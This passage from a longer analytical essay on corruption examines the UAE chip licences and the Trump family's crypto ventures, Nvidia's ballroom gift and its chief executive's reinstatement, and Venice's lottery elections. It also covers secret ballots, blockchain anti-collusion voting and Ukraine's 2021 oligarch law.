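| 14 May 2025 | A preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, 100,000 of them for G42 |
| 29 May 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) drops its lawsuit against Binance |
| 22 October 2025 | Trump pardons Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty to a money-laundering compliance offence |
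| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises G42 to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips |
| 31 January 2026 | The Wall Street Journal reveals Aryam's stake |
| 10 July 2026 | The Commerce Department lets G42 receive advanced chips without individual licences |

In *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the July decision by citing the UAE's military partnership with the United States and its promises to prevent the diversion of sensitive technology and to match its AI investments at home with investments in America. The rule widens exceptions to licensing but still requires the government to approve each recipient by name (National Law Review, 2026), so some press accounts overstated the change. According to the law firm Steptoe, the only approved companies are G42 and its affiliate Core42, and their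 status lapses on 6 April 2027 unless the government gives notice. MGX gets a favourable review of its licence applications but no exemption.

### Why the timing is weak evidence

In June 2026 Democratic staff on the Senate Banking Committee published *American National Security FOR SALE*, a report criticizing the deal. It lists ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investment, including most of those in the table. It concludes only that these actions "raise the possibility" of a pay-to-play scheme.

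World Liberty called any link between the investment and chip policy "100% false". The White House said that Trump has no conflicts of interest because his assets are in a trust that his children manage. He still benefits from the trust. According to The Defiant, Trump has said that he did not know about the deal when his son signed it. If that is true, he could not have promised anything in return at the time of the signing, but he may have learned about the deal later, and people around him may have known about it.

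The New York Times interviewed more than 75 people about the chips and the Binance transaction, Common Dreams reports. The Times found no evidence that either side explicitly offered one deal in return for the other, according to a passage quoted in Mediaite's *NYT Bombshell*.

The timing is stronger evidence of a bribe if the government was unlikely to approve the chips without the investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer starts with a 20% suspicion that the investment was a bribe, and that a bribe would have had a 95% chance of leading to approval. If the administration had a 60% chance of approving the chips for its own reasons, the approval should raise the suspicion only to about 28%. If that chance was 10%, the suspicion should rise to about 70%.

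There is evidence for both views. American intelligence officials had long worried about G42's ties to China, and the previous administration had capped the UAE's supply, so an ordinary government might well have refused the sale. But Trump's administration wanted to sell American chips widely. It withdrew the caps for many countries, and it gave Humain, a Saudi company, the same allowance on the day it authorised G42's purchase. Saudi Arabia is an imperfect comparison, because the Trump family's property business has partners there too. The Senate staff also searched only for decisions that helped the UAE, and a similar search would produce a suspicious-looking list for almost any close ally.

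The terms of the investment are somewhat better evidence of a bargain than its timing. The price valued World Liberty at about $1.02 billion when its only product was its own cryptocurrency, and the Senate staff call the terms unusually favourable to the Trumps. But an investor might pay a lot for a president's name because it appeals to customers. After the deal, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. They were helping to oversee the president's company while their own company waited for decisions from his government, which is a conflict of interest whether or not anybody struck a bargain.

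Another investor, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, spent $75 million on World Liberty's coins while the SEC was suing him for fraud. In February 2025 the SEC asked the judge to pause the case so it could explore a settlement. Sun denied the charges and said he simply believed in the project. World Liberty's spokesman said no investor had ever asked for political favours.

Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 reported more than $1.4 billion in cryptocurrency proceeds and royalties, though this is not net profit. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, attributed $263 million of it to the UAE deal. The Washington Post listed $65 million from an equity sale and $196 million from a stablecoin transaction, a total of $261 million, so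 Warren may have combined the two.

### Nvidia's licences and its gift to the ballroom

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has campaigned openly for permission to sell AI chips to China. In January 2026 he won Trump's approval to sell the H200, a powerful but older model, if a third party reviewed the chips before export. Occhino (2026), in *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him*, adds that his lobbying reportedly frustrated national security officials. Such lobbying is lawful, and Huang can argue that America gains if China depends on American chips.

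In October 2025 Nvidia had also given $25 million towards a new White House ballroom, one of Trump's favourite projects. This was about 8% of the more than $330 million that donors had committed. The company asked for anonymity. Huang acknowledged a donation that month but did not disclose the amount, which he confirmed to senators in December 2026.

Several members of Congress have described Huang's closed-door testimony about the gift, but the transcript is not public. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said the White House had solicited the money, according to IBTimes UK's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang Admits Deleting Messages With Donald Trump*. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, said the request came while the administration was reviewing its controls on chip exports. Huang testified that a White House official, not Trump,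 had asked him for the gift and that it was unconnected to the review. Lawmakers said he described the gift as patriotic.

A company that needs licences may find such a request hard to refuse, as Russian businessmen did when the Kremlin wanted a palace renovated, and the gift would then look like coercion. But Nvidia got its H200 approval a few months later and may have come out ahead, in which case "coercion" does not fit well either. The size and date of the gift cannot show which description is right, or whether Nvidia would have received the approval anyway.

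### How Nvidia's board changed its mind

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports that a foreign intelligence service had targeted him. The reports also raised questions about Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore that investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia's chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Five days later Nvidia's chair, Harvey Jones, told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

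On Sunday 22 November Trump wrote that he hoped Nvidia would reinstate Huang. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day. Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them." Semafor reported that Trump had dialled into a board meeting hours before the vote, according to Outlook India's *Ro Khanna Says JD Vance Called Nvidia Board To Reinstate Jensen Huang*.

Vice President JD Vance's role is less certain. Khanna first said Huang had testified that Vance called the board. Later that evening, Khanna said that Vance had called Huang and offered to vouch for him, and that the transcript would show whether Vance had also spoken to the board. Neither Vance nor the White House had responded when the reports came out.

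Nvidia said that the board, after meeting with Huang, was satisfied with his candour and his ability to lead the company. It said the board was also confident, based on "input from senior levels of the United States government", that his return posed no risk to national security. The company did not name the officials. The directors promised that a committee of independent members would finish investigating the reports about Huang. They also set up a committee on export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

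The weak point is the board's source of information. Directors of a chip company cannot judge a foreign intelligence operation alone, so they had good reason to ask the government. But the president had already said publicly what answer he wanted. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump cited the attorney general's assurance that officials had no evidence of Huang breaking the law. At the time, the Justice Department was investigating the smuggling of Nvidia's chips and had subpoenaed the company, though a person familiar with the matter said Nvidia was not a target.

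The board also had commercial reasons to bring Huang back. Nvidia's shares rose by more than 30% on the day of the announcement, adding nearly $1 trillion to its market value, so shareholders plainly wanted him to return. Trump has acknowledged that the falling stock market helped prompt his intervention, which gave him a political motive that did not depend on any gift. The $25 million was about one forty-thousandth of the day's gain. This is equally consistent with a very profitable exchange of favours and with a president who only wanted share prices to recover.

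Critics doubted the directors' independence. The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (2026) reports that three of the ten, including Jones, had served since 1993, when the company was founded. Long service might explain why the directors wanted Huang back, but it explains less well why they had ruled out his return six days earlier.

### The December hearings

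On 1 December, House members from both parties questioned Huang in private for nearly 12 hours. The Republican chair of the Foreign Affairs Committee, Brian Mast, accused him of "willful blindness" to the security risks of his products. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified the next day. Lawmakers told reporters that Huang had portrayed Teter as responsible for compliance with export controls, but that Teter said he was not in charge of it.

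Huang then appeared in public before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to the Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he accepted that smugglers had taken computers with Nvidia's chips into China, but said the company had never knowingly diverted its technology. He said Nvidia had tried to inspect shipments to Megaspeed, had put the customer on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some of the checks, and had found no proof that it smuggled chips. In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said that smuggling was too complex for any one company to stop.

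Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, told Huang that his "cozy, backscratching relation with the president" had compromised national security. The hearing did not prove this allegation, but Huang confirmed that he had attended a $1 million dinner at Trump's estate in Florida. According to Meeks, Huang had told the House committees that an automatic setting deleted some of his messages with the president. Those messages might have shown whether anyone connected the ballroom with the licences.

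KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that the House Intelligence Committee has asked Huang to attend a classified hearing on 9 December, and that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, is to testify under oath on 17 December.

### Musk's alliance, break and return

Elon Musk and Trump began as open allies, and Musk made the campaign gifts described in the first section. In early 2025 Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, a temporary office that cut staff and spending across the government, including at agencies that regulate his companies. He was an unpaid adviser who also owned a carmaker and a rocket company, so he had obvious conflicts of interest.

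Musk left the government at the end of May 2025, and within days he and Trump were quarrelling publicly over Trump's budget bill. Trump suggested ending the government's contracts with Musk's companies. Musk answered that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat. Each could seriously harm the other, whereas Khodorkovsky could not seriously harm Putin in 2003. The government also needed SpaceX's rockets, and the company could have gone to court over a cancelled contract.

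Tan, Griffith and Schleifer report in *Tech billionaires face tricky political waters after Democratic sweep* that by September 2026 Musk was among the executives at a White House lunch about AI. The two sides may have reconciled because they were friends again, because they both opposed regulation, or just because they judged that the quarrel was hurting them both.

Federal decisions in 2025 both helped and hurt Musk's companies. In February, the Justice Department dropped a case accusing SpaceX of refusing to hire refugees. That helped Musk, but a judge had already blocked the case in 2023, which gave officials an independent reason to drop it. The budget law that Trump signed in July ended the tax credit for buyers of electric cars, which hurt Tesla. Musk would presumably have kept the credit if his donations had bought the government's obedience, and neither decision shows that they bought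 him improper influence.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). Anthropic signed despite its earlier dispute with the Defense Department, which a later section covers. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it morally binding and said he would choose someone to oversee it.

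There is a reasonable case for this cooperation. The companies know far more about their systems than officials do, and a government that treats them as enemies may learn about a danger too late. Legislation is also slow. A company that spends months on safety tests may fear losing customers to a rival that skips them, and a joint promise reduces this fear if the companies expect each other to keep it. The accord is public, so voters can compare what the signatories do with what they promised.

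A company that breaks its promise suffers only embarrassment, so the penalty F in the earlier inequality is close to zero. An auditor who depends on the company for fees has a reason to be lenient, and an overseer whom the president can dismiss has a reason to be lenient with the president's friends. Some signatories also want other things from the president. Nvidia, for example, needs export licences, and it had given to his ballroom less than a year earlier.

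Companies could instead cooperate by sharing what they know with an inspector who can fine them and whom the president cannot remove at will. A later section examines the audit laws that some states have passed and ways to keep auditors independent. The accord might be a useful first step towards such a system, but it would do harm if legislators treated it as a reason not to build one.

### AI money on both sides

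Tan and colleagues describe two years in which technology billionaires and their companies gave to causes Trump favoured and generally got what they wanted. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports Trump. Some of the money came through cryptocurrency. Ondo Finance, a partner of World Liberty, donated $1 million to the inauguration and got an invitation to a dinner with several of Trump's cabinet nominees.

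AI companies and investors have also funded groups that support candidates from both parties. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backed the political fund Leading the Future, which supports candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stricter rules.

This division matters because if the whole industry wanted the same policy and paid both parties for it, voters could not choose a different one. Rival donors can at least expose each other. But both groups are from the AI industry, and people outside it have no comparable fund.

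Campaign donations also have to appear in public records, at least in principle. But a donor to the ballroom could ask to remain anonymous, and a buyer of World Liberty's coins did not need to register as a political donor. Federal law bars foreigners from contributing to presidential campaigns or inaugurations, but some foreign buyers told The New York Times that they bought the coins to support Trump.

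### What the emoluments clause and bribery law leave out

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause bars federal officeholders from accepting gifts or emoluments (roughly, payments or profits) from foreign states without Congress's consent. The clause seems to cover a payment from an investment vehicle backed by a foreign government's security adviser. However, IBTimes UK reports that whether it applies to the World Liberty investment is disputed, and that no court has ruled the deal a violation.

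A defender of the deal could argue that Aryam is a private investment vehicle, so a court would have to decide whether its money counts as the UAE's. The defender could add that Aryam bought shares, and a fair price for shares may not be an emolument, and that the two sides signed four days before Trump took office. A challenger could reply that the company kept earning money for him afterwards, some of it from Tahnoon's other firm.

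It is harder to find someone who can bring the challenge. During Trump's first term, members of Congress, two local governments, and a watchdog group joined by several business owners sued him over foreign payments to his hotels. An appeals court ruled in 2020 that individual members of Congress had no right to sue. The Supreme Court ended the other cases as moot in January 2021, after he had left office, so four years of litigation produced no final ruling on what the clause means. Congress as a whole could act, but only if the president's party loses control of it or turns against him.

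Bribery law has a different gap because a quid pro quo is hard to prove. Since 1991 the Supreme Court has required prosecutors to show an explicit promise when the benefit is a campaign contribution. In 2016 it overturned the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia who had accepted gifts and loans from a businessman. It held that arranging meetings for a donor is not by itself an official act. Granting an export licence surely is an official act, but telephoning a private company's directors to help its chief executive might not be.

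Presidents are also exempt from federal conflict-of-interest laws, as Trump has noted, and in 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that they are largely immune from prosecution for official acts. The law is therefore strictest about secret cash for a named favour and much looser about investments in a family business or donations to a public building. This matters because, in the first section's example, the price of silence was lowest when the payment was lawful.

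### Which checks acted

Journalists did most of the early investigating. The New York Times won a Pulitzer Prize for its reporting on the Trump family's businesses, and the Wall Street Journal found the Aryam contract. Reporters also spoke to entrepreneurs who had rejected World Liberty's offers as unethical. Still, the public learned of Aryam's stake only after the chip agreement and most of the other decisions. In May 2025, during the chip negotiations, Eric Trump declined to tell Fortune who the investors were.

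Prosecutors are harder to assess because their work is mostly secret. The federal Justice Department is investigating chip smuggling, but it answers to a president who has already declared that Huang did nothing wrong. California's Justice Department, which does not answer to him, has asked Nvidia whether advanced chips or confidential information may have reached China and whether the company misled investors. Federal regulators are in a similar position with World Liberty. The president appoints the head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which in August 2026 gave the company preliminary approval to open a national trust bank.

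Congress treated World Liberty and Nvidia very differently. Democrats asked for hearings on World Liberty in the summer of 2026, but Republican chairs controlled the agenda. An earlier Democratic attempt to bar the Trump family from issuing a stablecoin had failed. Republican chairs questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, within weeks of his resignation, and were as harsh as the Democrats. Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, told Huang he could join "the cleanup crew or the coverup crew" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Republicans and Democrats have also sponsored bills together to tighten controls on chips.

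Levinson and Pildes would have expected the first response, since members of a president's party gain little from investigating him. The second response suggests that party loyalty has limits when an issue divides the party, as sales to China do. Huang was also easier to question than Trump. During the hearing, the president wrote that the investigation should be "strong, tough, and concise" and that Huang should be free to return to work if it found nothing important.

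The November midterm elections may matter more than any of this. Tan and colleagues report that Democrats won after campaigning against technology elites, data centres and the threat of AI to jobs. The industry's allies lost despite its money, though voters had many reasons for their choices and probably few were thinking mainly about export licences. Warren is likely to become chair of the Banking Committee in January 2027. She could then seek World Liberty's contract with Aryam and the messages that led to it, and have the officials who approved G42's chips testify under oath.

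## Choosing by lot and voting in secret: Venice and the secret ballot

Vladimiro Montesinos knew which five judges sat on Peru's Supreme Court, and he could check whether a broadcaster was keeping his side of a bargain by watching the news. If a lottery had picked the judges for each case at the last moment, he could not have known in advance whom to pay. Secret voting also makes such bargains harder, because someone who sells a vote cannot prove afterwards that he delivered it. The Republic of Venice used lotteries for more than five centuries to choose its doge, who held its highest office for life.

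### Ten rounds to elect a doge

The electors came from the Great Council, an assembly of oligarchs that had about 480 members when the procedure began in 1268. Venice kept the procedure, with small changes, until the republic fell in 1797. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, sets out the rounds:

| Round | What happens | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lot picks 30 council members aged 30 or over | – |
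| 2 | The lot cuts the 30 to 9 | – |
| 3 | The 9 name 40 | 7 of 9 for each name |
| 4 | The lot cuts the 40 to 12 | – |
| 5 | The 12 name 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | The lot cuts the 25 to 9 | – |
| 7 | The 9 name 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | The lot cuts the 45 to 11 | – |
| 9 | The 11 name 41 electors | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | The 41 elect the doge | 25 of 41 |

No committee could include two members of the same family, and a nominee's relatives could not vote on him.

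Venice could have combined the first two draws into one. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, suspect that it kept them separate because 480 balls are hard to mix properly in an urn and 30 are much easier. They also noticed that each naming round required approvals from three quarters of the committee, rounded up. This threshold prevents two or three small factions from combining to outvote the largest one.

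### What a faction could expect

A faction with nine of the eleven men in round 9 could fill the final college with its own people and choose the doge. Suppose it holds 30% of the pool from which the lot draws the eleven. If the draws are independent, the binomial formula gives

P(at least 9 of 11) = 55 × 0.3⁹ × 0.7² + 11 × 0.3¹⁰ × 0.7 + 0.3¹¹ ≈ 0.00058,

or about once in 1,700 draws. Blocking is much easier. Three members are enough to deny everyone else nine votes, and the faction gets at least three about 69% of the time. Both figures are rough, because the pool has only 45 men and the lot cannot pick anyone twice. A faction with 14 of the 45 would control the eleven only about once in 10,500 draws, and could block about 75% of the time.

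A faction's chance of winning the whole election is much better than its chance of controlling that one round. Mowbray and Gollmann calculated it for two factions whose members never change sides. They assumed that when neither faction had enough approvals, the two would share the next committee's places in proportion to their strength. On these assumptions, the nine men left after round 2 matter most. If a large enough faction has seven of them, it can name all 40 members of the next committee and keep control to the end. If it has two or fewer, its candidate cannot win. Its chance is about 20% with three, 39% with four, 61% with five and 80% with six. Averaged over all possible draws, a faction with 30% of the council elects the doge about 19% of the time, whereas it would always lose a simple majority vote.

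Molinari proves that in a simpler two-round version, a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the council. She also explains why a lottery makes it less tempting to buy a few votes. If the whole council voted and four fifths had to agree, a faction with slightly less than a fifth of the votes would have no say, while one with slightly more could force the majority to negotiate. A few defectors would then be very valuable. With a lottery, the chance of winning rises gradually as a faction grows, so no small group of votes is especially valuable.

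### What a bribe could buy

In a simple majority vote of 480 men, a briber could guarantee victory by bribing 241. Under the Venetian procedure, he would need to bribe about 370, or 77% of the council, to be 90% sure of winning, according to Mowbray and Gollmann's formula.

Suppose every bribe costs the same and the briber has no other supporters. With a simple majority, he profits if the dogeship is worth more to him than 241 bribes. With the lottery, his best plan is to buy about three quarters of the council and accept some risk of losing. To profit on average, he would have to value the office at about 410 bribes. The lottery therefore makes the election about 70% more expensive to buy. But it also gives someone who can afford to buy only 30% of the council a 19% chance of winning instead of none.

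These figures assume that the candidate pays before the draw. A candidate who already had 43 supporters from different families could instead wait until the lot had picked the nine, and would then need at most seven bribes. Isolating the voters was therefore important, and in the published version of her paper Molinari (2020) notes that Venice sequestered them to prevent fraud and bribery. A candidate could still have promised money to the whole council in advance, payable only to men who were picked by lot and then supported him. Isolation does not prevent such a promise, but secret voting makes it much harder to carry out because the candidate cannot tell whom he owes.

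The draw was another weak point. At first an oligarch drew the balls. From 1328 a boy drew them. On election day, the youngest member of the inner council went to pray at St Mark's and then picked the first boy he saw. Mowbray and Gollmann point out that a faction could have trained a boy and sent him out at the right moment. They suggest choosing the meeting place at the last minute and involving more than one oligarch in the choice.

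### The final vote

The 41 electors could approve as many candidates as they liked. *Approval voting and strategy analysis* (Lines 1986) showed that this system gives electors reason to vote honestly if they vote on all the candidates at once, because a minority can support its favourite without helping anyone it dislikes. At first, though, Venice's electors voted on the candidates one at a time, which allowed tactical voting. In 1423 Francesco Foscari rose from 17 approvals in the ninth ballot to 26 in the tenth and became doge. His supporters had allegedly voted for a man nobody wanted, to entice others to Foscari, and then suddenly switched to him.

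Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, asked why the winner needed 25 votes. Ten years earlier, two economists had proved that, under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, a well-chosen supermajority produces a single winner whom no rival could beat by the same margin. Coggins and Perali found that Venice's threshold agrees with the formula. If the assumptions held, a losing faction could not reopen the contest with another candidate.

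Neither analysis explains why there were ten rounds. Mowbray and Gollmann found that each added pair of rounds helped minorities less than the one before, and that a seven-round version would have worked almost identically. They suspect that the rest was "security theatre", a public display that reassures people without making anything safer. The display may still have been useful, since taking part in a long ritual committed the oligarchs to accepting the result. But complexity alone did not bring peace. Genoa's constitution of 1528 also combined votes, nominations and lots, yet Molinari's simulation in *Much ado about nothing* found that system too biased to reconcile the nobility.

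### How the rich families closed the council

Venice kept the dogeship from becoming a family possession. In the 75 elections under the 1268 procedure, a doge's relative succeeded him directly only twice. The lottery was only partly responsible, because sons had already stopped succeeding their fathers in the eleventh century, when doges lost the right to appoint a co-regent. The lottery also did nothing to stop a group of rich families from taking permanent control of the Great Council, from which the names were drawn.

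Puga and Trefler, in *International Trade and Institutional Change* (2014), reconstructed this takeover from lists of 8,178 members' names. In the early 1260s, 162 families had seats. By the mid-1290s, 47 of these families had none, and 50 new families held 13% of the seats. Most of the newcomers had made money in long-distance trade. Several older families were declining, including the Falier, who fell from sixth to seventeenth in number of seats.

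The established families responded by changing the rules for membership. After four failed attempts, a motion passed in February 1297 that gave control of elections to the Council of Forty, which older and powerful families dominated. Anyone who had served in the previous four years could return with the support of 12 of the Forty, while outsiders faced much greater obstacles. From 1319 a new member had to prove that a paternal ancestor had sat in the council, and by 1323 membership was fully hereditary.

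The families also won over possible opponents by giving them council seats. They admitted 107 families that had held no seats in the mid-1290s, and the council more than doubled, to about 950 members. A seat was valuable because it was hereditary and gave a family's descendants a share in the privileges of the nobility. After an armed revolt nearly succeeded in 1310, the council set up the Council of Ten, a secretive body that hunted down the rebels and soon had its own police.

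Members then used their political monopoly to make money. The state took over the convoys of galleys that carried the most valuable goods and auctioned the right to operate them, but only nobles could bid. A law of 1324 also prevented merchants from shipping goods worth more than their assessed wealth. Puga and Trefler measured the effect using contracts in which an investor financed a travelling merchant. Commoners took part in 51% of the surviving contracts from 1241 to 1261, 27% of those from 1310 to 1323, and only one of the 34 from 1324 to 1342. The sample is small, but the contracts of a single notary who worked before and after 1324 show a similar drop. By 1506 one galley operator was being told to fix prices with the others when buying wool in Valencia and when selling it in Venice.

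The election procedure made it hard for one faction to take the dogeship from the others. But the families had a common interest in keeping newcomers out, and a lottery among their members would pick people who shared that interest. Mowbray and Gollmann found that 70 of the 75 doges came from families that had a seat in 1297.

### Ordinary citizens drawn by lot

In *Machiavellian Democracy* (2011), the political theorist John McCormick proposes a People's Tribunate for the United States, modelled on the officials who defended the common people in ancient Rome. Each year a lottery would pick 51 private citizens as tribunes, excluding experienced politicians and the richest tenth of households. During their year the tribunes could veto one act of Congress, one executive order and one Supreme Court decision. They could also call a national referendum and start impeachment proceedings.

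Excluding the rich from the tribunate does not stop them from bribing its members. The tribunes' names would be public for their year in office, and a donor who wanted to protect a law from their veto would need to bribe only 26 of the 51. Because a tribune has no career in the post to lose, the honest reward w in the earlier formula for the price of silence would be low, and deterring bribes would require a high chance of detection and a severe penalty.

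Samuel Bagg, another political theorist, would give the lottery a narrower role. In *Sortition as Anti-Corruption* (2022), he argues that elites could easily capture a legislature of randomly chosen citizens. He would instead use citizen panels for oversight, particularly where officials have a conflict of interest, such as when they draw their own electoral districts. A panel that meets briefly to answer one question gives a briber less time to find its members and less to gain from bribing each one. The same reasoning supports randomly choosing both the auditors and whom they audit, which a later section covers.

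Critics doubt that ordinary people can judge complicated matters. A panel asked to review South Africa's locomotive contracts would have had to decide whether a budget already included currency hedging, a question on which the commission of inquiry needed an actuary. Criminal juries also hear difficult evidence, but lawyers on both sides explain it and a judge keeps order. Citizen panels would probably need similar help. They are better suited to deciding whether an explanation is good enough, or whether a prosecutor should look further, than to writing a procurement law.

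The panel's staff may be a bigger danger. They choose the experts, write the briefing papers and stay on after the members leave, so a briber might pay them instead of the citizens. If opposing parties could each call their own witnesses, as in a trial, the staff would have less control over what the panel hears. That works only when there is an opposing party with the money and information to take part.

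Voters can neither elect nor remove a randomly chosen panel. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that everyone else would have to defer blindly to its decisions. This objection is strong against a panel that makes laws, but weaker against one that can only publish findings, refer a case to prosecutors or call a referendum, because others then make the final decision.

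### The secret ballot as a bar to proof

The secret ballot raises the price of a vote. Suppose a voter would switch his vote to the other side for any payment above 10. If the buyer can watch him vote and pays only if he votes as agreed, the vote costs slightly more than 10. If the buyer has only a one-in-ten chance of finding out how he voted, and pays unless he catches the voter cheating, the buyer must offer more than 100. If the buyer can never find out, the voter can take the money and vote as he likes, so no payment is large enough to secure his vote.

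*Land and Power* (2008), by Jean-Marie Baland and James Robinson, studies what happened when Chile adopted an effective secret ballot in 1958. It describes how Chilean landlords had controlled the votes of workers who lived on their estates. The workers received somewhat better terms than they could get elsewhere, so they had something to lose if the landlord dismissed them. Before the reform, the parties supplied their own ballot papers, so a landlord could hand a worker a paper and see that he used it. The reform introduced a single official ballot, which voters marked in private.

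Before the reform, the right-wing parties that landowners favoured did much better in areas with many such workers than elsewhere. Afterwards the difference disappeared. A national swing to the left would not explain this, because it should have affected both kinds of area. The sudden change fits the ballot explanation well, though a party that began courting rural workers in the same years might have produced a similar pattern.

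The secret ballot does not stop every kind of vote buying. A buyer can pay opponents to stay at home, since he can see who goes to the polling station. Gary Cox and Morgan Kousser, in *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), found signs in newspaper reports that buyers in rural New York shifted to this method after the state adopted the secret ballot. A buyer can also reward a whole village if his candidate's published total there is high enough, which works best where polling stations are small. A voter with a phone can photograph his ballot, and one who votes by post can fill it in while the buyer watches. Privacy has to be compulsory, because a voter who is allowed to prove how he voted can sell the proof, and an employer can demand it.

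### Whether legislators should vote in secret

Legislators mostly vote in the open so that the people they represent can judge them, but lobbyists can then also see whether they got what they paid for. James D'Angelo and Brent Ranalli argue in *The Dark Side of Sunlight* (2019) that lobbyists benefit more from this openness than voters do. Companies affected by a tax bill follow its amendments closely, but few voters do. D'Angelo and Ranalli blame reforms that Congress adopted in 1970, which made many more votes and committee meetings public.

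An open vote can also be cheap to buy. Ernesto Dal Bó showed in *Bribing Voters* (2007) how a buyer can exploit the fact that one vote is rarely decisive. Suppose 101 legislators would each lose 10 if a bill passed. Buying a bare majority of 51 individually would cost at least 510. Instead, the buyer promises each member 11 for a yes vote that proves decisive and 0.1 for any other yes vote. Each member does better by voting yes, whatever he expects the others to do. The bill passes by 101 to 0, nobody's vote is decisive, and the buyer pays about 10 in total. To make the promise believable, he must be able to pay up to 561, because all 51 yes votes would be decisive in a 51 to 50 result. The scheme works only if the buyer can see how each member voted.

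Defenders of open voting reply that a legislator who votes in secret can promise voters one thing and do another. Journalists and election opponents read the record even if most citizens don't. The growth of lobbying after 1970 is weak evidence against the reforms, because the government was regulating more industries in the same period, which gave companies more reason to lobby. Even with secret votes, a donor could still reward a party leader for the overall result.

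Party leaders may gain the most from open votes. *Transparency in Parliamentary Voting* (2018), by Christine Benesch, Monika Bütler and Katharina Hofer, found that members of the upper house of the Swiss parliament departed from their party's position less often when their votes were published by default. Open votes may therefore help a donor who has already won over the party leader.

In August 2017 South Africa's parliament held a secret vote of no confidence in President Jacob Zuma. He survived by 198 votes to 177, but at least two dozen members of his own party must have voted against him, more than had been willing to oppose him openly. Secrecy has a good case when legislators decide whether to keep a leader who can end their careers. The case is weaker for ordinary laws, because voters then lose their main evidence of what their representatives have done.

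### Digital votes that a buyer cannot check

Online voting removes the private booth and can also give vote buyers proof of how people voted. On a public blockchain, a shared record that anyone can read, a computer program could check a vote and pay the bribe automatically. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, described a bribe similar to Dal Bó's. The attacker promises to pay people who vote for his side, but only if that side loses. If they all believe him and switch their votes, his side wins and he owes nothing.

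His *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure* (2019) tries to give an online voter the protection of a booth. It works as follows:

1. Each eligible voter registers a digital key, which he uses to sign his votes.
2. He encrypts his vote so that only the operator of the election can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. At any time before the deadline, he can send another encrypted message that replaces his key with a new one. Votes signed with the old key no longer count.
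4. After the deadline, the operator decrypts the messages and publishes the result. He adds a zero-knowledge proof, which lets anyone check that he counted correctly without seeing the individual votes.

A voter can therefore secretly change his key and then sign a vote in front of a buyer. The buyer sees a genuine message on the blockchain, and the voter can show him its contents, but the buyer still cannot tell whether the vote counted.

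The method fails if the buyer controls the voter from the start. If a voter sells his key before using it, the buyer may change it first and lock him out. An employer could make workers vote on a device he supervises until the deadline. The system also needs a reliable list of real people, because otherwise a rich buyer could register a thousand false identities instead of bribing voters.

The operator is also a risk, because he can read every vote and could tell a buyer which voters had voted as agreed, though he cannot falsify the count or leave out a vote without invalidating the proof. Buterin suggests that several operators could share the work, using cryptography that prevents any one of them from reading the votes alone. A buyer would then have to corrupt the whole group, which would be difficult if its members were independent but easy if they all worked for the same company.

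## Ukraine's law against oligarchs

In 2021 Ukraine adopted a law to restrain oligarchs themselves, rather than make officials and voters harder to buy, as lotteries and secret ballots do. The state would publish a register of oligarchs, bar them from funding parties and require officials to report conversations with them. President Volodymyr Zelensky had won a landslide in 2019 after promising to curb the tycoons who had dominated Ukrainian business since 1991 and had great influence in politics and the media. One of them, Ihor Kolomoisky, owned the channel that had broadcast the comedy series that made Zelensky famous.

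Parliament passed the law on 23 September 2021 with 279 votes out of 450. The day before, someone had shot at the car of Serhiy Shefir, one of Zelensky's closest aides, who was unharmed. Zelensky's team suggested that anger at the law might have been the motive, according to TRT World's *Ukraine parliament passes law to order 'oligarchs' to stay out of politics*. Zelensky signed the law on 5 November.

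### Three criteria out of four

The law's stated purpose is to end the conflict of interest that arises when politicians, media and big business merge. It defines an oligarch as anyone who meets at least three of four criteria, which appear in English in the Centre of Policy and Legal Reform's *On amending the Law of Ukraine “On preventing threats to national security”* (2025):

- **Political activity.** The person holds high office, is close to someone who does, helps to run a party, or has paid for a party, a campaign or a demonstration with political demands.
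- **Media influence.** He owns or controls a media outlet, directly or through a contract or financing.
- **A monopoly.** He is the ultimate owner of a company that dominates its market and has kept or strengthened that position for a year.
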